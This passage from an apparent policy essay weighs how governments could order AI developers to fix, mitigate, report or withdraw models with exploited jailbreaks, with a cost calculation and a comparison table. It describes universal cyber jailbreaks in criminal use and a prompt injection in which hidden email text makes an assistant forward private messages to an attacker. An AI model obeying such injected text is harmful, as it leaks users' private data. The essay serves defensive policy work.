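Keeping an order private does less harm for a jailbreak than for a software flaw. The KEV catalogue has to be public because thousands of organisations must patch their own copies of a product. With a hosted model, only one company has to act, and its users can do nothing useful with the information. Privacy does prevent the public from checking whether the developer complied, but the authority could partly make up for this by publishing how many orders it had issued and which companies had missed their deadlines.

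Keeping a prompt injection flaw secret does more harm when customers configure the product themselves, because they won't know to turn off the dangerous feature.

Publicly listing an exploited jailbreak could spread it from one gang to everyone. That would be a big change, even though supporters of listing can fairly point out that some criminals already know about any jailbreak on such a list.

#### A rough calculation

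How much these objections matter depends partly on numbers. Suppose criminals use a jailbreak for ten attacks a day. With no deadline, the developer releases a carefully tested classifier on day 44. With a 14-day deadline, it releases a hasty one on day 14 and replaces it with the careful one on day 44. The deadline therefore makes a difference for 30 days, during which criminals would otherwise have carried out 300 attacks.

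Suppose also that 70% of the attackers switch to another model that serves them equally well, and that half of the rest find a rewording that works. The deadline then prevents

300 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 45 attacks.

If the hasty classifier wrongly refuses 5,000 more requests a day than the careful one, that adds up to 150,000 extra refusals over those 30 days, or about 3,300 for each attack prevented. If 95% of attackers switch instead of 70%, the deadline prevents only seven or eight attacks, with 20,000 extra refusals for each.

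These numbers are invented, but they show that switching reduces the benefit of a deadline without necessarily eliminating it. Severity also matters a great deal, because refusing 3,300 harmless requests is justified if it prevents an attack that would close a hospital, but clearly not if it prevents one more phishing email. The fourth claim is therefore likely to be true only of severe jailbreaks, in models that give attackers help they can't easily get elsewhere.

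### Five designs and who could impose them

An authority could choose from at least five kinds of order and doesn't have to demand a fix. The three main ways a government can impose these orders are its own purchasing, a new law and export controls.

#### A deadline to fix

The simplest design follows the KEV catalogue and requires the developer to remove the flaw by a set date. A government could put this requirement in its contracts, or a legislature could apply it to every developer. Export controls are a poor fit because they govern who may receive a product, not what its maker does to it. The requirement is reasonable for a flaw in ordinary code, but no developer can show that it has removed the flaw behind a jailbreak.

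#### A deadline to mitigate and pass a retest

A mandated deadline could require the developer to make the jailbreak fail nearly every time, with someone else checking the result. Purchasing rules are already close to this, because FedRAMP accepts mitigations from cloud services that want to keep their certification. An agency could also require a retest in its own contracts. Wiley Rein's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* predicts that contracting officers will start putting the requirements of Directive 26-04 into contractors' statements of work.

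Government purchasing terms can also benefit other users, because a developer that improves a classifier to meet them may well use it for everybody. But developers that sell nothing to the government can ignore them.

A law could apply to every developer in the country. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that senators were discussing a bill with such a requirement, which would give the federal courts a role. An exploited universal jailbreak could plausibly be a known major risk, but a court would take much longer than 14 days to decide that.

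#### A deadline to assess and notify

The developer would have to grade the jailbreak within a few days and tell the authority, other affected developers and any customers who can protect themselves. This needs a law, or a contract term for companies that sell to the government. Legislators could adapt the reporting laws in California and New York to require a report when a jailbreak is exploited rather than when it causes harm. This is the easiest of the five designs to obey, but it doesn't stop anyone from using the jailbreak.

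#### An order to restrict or withdraw the model if mitigation fails

This design gives the developer time to mitigate and takes effect only if the retest goes badly. The US government showed in June 2026 that export controls can take a model offline within hours, although it didn't wait to see whether a mitigation would work. Export controls are poorly suited to this purpose because they restrict access only by foreigners. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, but a developer that could might have kept serving Americans, including American criminals.

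Congress has considered more direct powers. A bill sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would let the government block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws. Under the version in Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions.

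Those proposals were under negotiation in the summer and September. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office, shows that a bipartisan House group had reached the outline stage by 19 November.

#### A standing requirement

The last design sets a level of robustness that a model must maintain at all times, rather than deadlines for particular jailbreaks. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, version 1.0, is the most developed example. It uses the same combinations of common jailbreak techniques as the leaderboard tests. To meet the standard, a developer must have reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily found version of these attacks reliably gets usable help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

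Timm and colleagues based the standard on defences that some developers already use, so a company can't easily call it impossible to meet. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not meet it in July. The standard also avoids two of the hardest problems with a catalogue, because nobody has to decide what counts as one jailbreak or prove that criminals are using it.

FAR.AI proposes the standard as a possible condition for public purchasing. A legislature could also adopt it or a similar one, which would fit the demand for binding standards in the letter that FAR.AI signed. Since FAR.AI both wrote the standard and runs the tests, a government might want a different body to do one of those jobs.

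The standard is deliberately low. Like the leaderboard tests, version 1.0 leaves out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, and FAR.AI says passing doesn't mean a model is secure. The leaderboard also ranks models only by how hard they are to jailbreak, so a developer could improve its position by refusing more harmless requests.

A standing requirement doesn't remove the need for deadlines altogether. If a model that millions of people use fails the test, someone still has to decide how much time the developer gets to make it pass.

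#### The Paris Call

Governments and developers have also tried voluntary agreement. On 9 November 2026 a group of them signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security (available as the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). The signatories promise to develop rapid alert systems and to share information about serious cyber incidents and early signs of serious harm, but the text sets no deadline for fixing, mitigating or reporting anything.

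In the declaration, developers commit to having mechanisms that can shut down model operations "within their control". These would make an order to withdraw a hosted model easier to carry out, but they don't cover copies that other people have downloaded. The declaration also acknowledges the risk from people removing safeguards, including by abliteration, and calls for addressing it while preserving the benefits of open-weight development, but doesn't say how.

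The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reports a safety group's criticism that the agreement lacks enforcement power, and notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. The Dutch government's text lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories, while The Next Web counted six countries and ten companies. On either count, the signatories include Anthropic and OpenAI, which developed the two models that held up in FAR.AI's tests, but not Google or SpaceXAI, which developed the two that didn't.

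### The designs on four cases

Four example flaws help illustrate the differences between the designs. The first is a narrow jailbreak that gets a hosted model to give slightly better help with one kind of exploit than free tools do. The second is a universal jailbreak that criminals are using to get a hosted model's help with cyberattacks. In the third, hidden text in an attacker's emails makes the recipient's assistant forward private messages to the attacker. The fourth is a jailbreak that makes a widely downloaded open-weight model help with cyberattacks.

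| Design | Narrow, low-severity jailbreak | Universal cyber jailbreak in criminal use | Prompt injection flaw in an email assistant | Jailbreak of an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix | Costs more in refusals than it saves | Developer can't show that it has complied | Works if the order names the route the data takes | Changes the next version, not existing copies |
| Mitigate and pass a retest | Possible, but a poor use of engineers' time | Good fit, with bans in days and a classifier in weeks | Good fit, and easy to test | Reaches companies that host the model, not private copies |
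| Assess and notify | A periodic total is enough | Lets other developers check their own models, but stops nobody | Lets customers change their settings | Warns defenders, if anyone notices the attacks |
| Restrict or withdraw if mitigation fails | Out of proportion | Works within hours, but affects every user | Can be limited to one feature | Too late, except for hosting companies and download sites |
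| Standing requirement (Minimal Standard) | Does not cover it | May prevent it, but requires nothing new if the model still passes | Version 1.0 does not test for it | Useful before release, if at all |

The Minimal Standard sensibly requires nothing for the narrow jailbreak, because FAR.AI's tests count only universal ones. The other four designs need a severity threshold to reach the same result, and how well that threshold works depends on how accurately severity is scored.

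GPT-5.6 Sol is an example of how the designs might differ in the second case. It held up in FAR.AI's tests but had a universal cyber jailbreak by August. FAR.AI's fixed set of attacks could have kept failing even then, so a developer bound only by the standard might have had no duty to respond. A deadline would have required OpenAI to mitigate the jailbreak if criminals had started using it.

The threat of withdrawal also matters, because developers have less reason to pass a retest if failing it has no consequences. But a withdrawal order is also the one most likely to waste effort, since criminals can move to another model the same day and legitimate users lose a tool they may have built products on. Before issuing one, an authority would need to be fairly sure that the model gave criminals something they couldn't get elsewhere.

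The email assistant is the easiest of the four cases, because a limit on what it can read or send is quick to apply and easy to test. Withdrawing it is much less disruptive than withdrawing a whole model, because it removes only one feature. Notification is also more useful than it is for a jailbreak, since customers can change their own settings. The Minimal Standard doesn't help here, because FAR.AI's tests send requests directly to a model and don't run it as an agent that reads other people's text.

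No design does much about the open-weight jailbreak, because each order reaches only people who still need someone else to give them access. Anything more has to happen before release, when testing what the model can do without its safeguards would be more informative than testing the safeguards. If the model proved too dangerous, the authority would have to stop the release, which is a far larger power than setting a repair deadline. The Senate draft that Stan describes might allow this.
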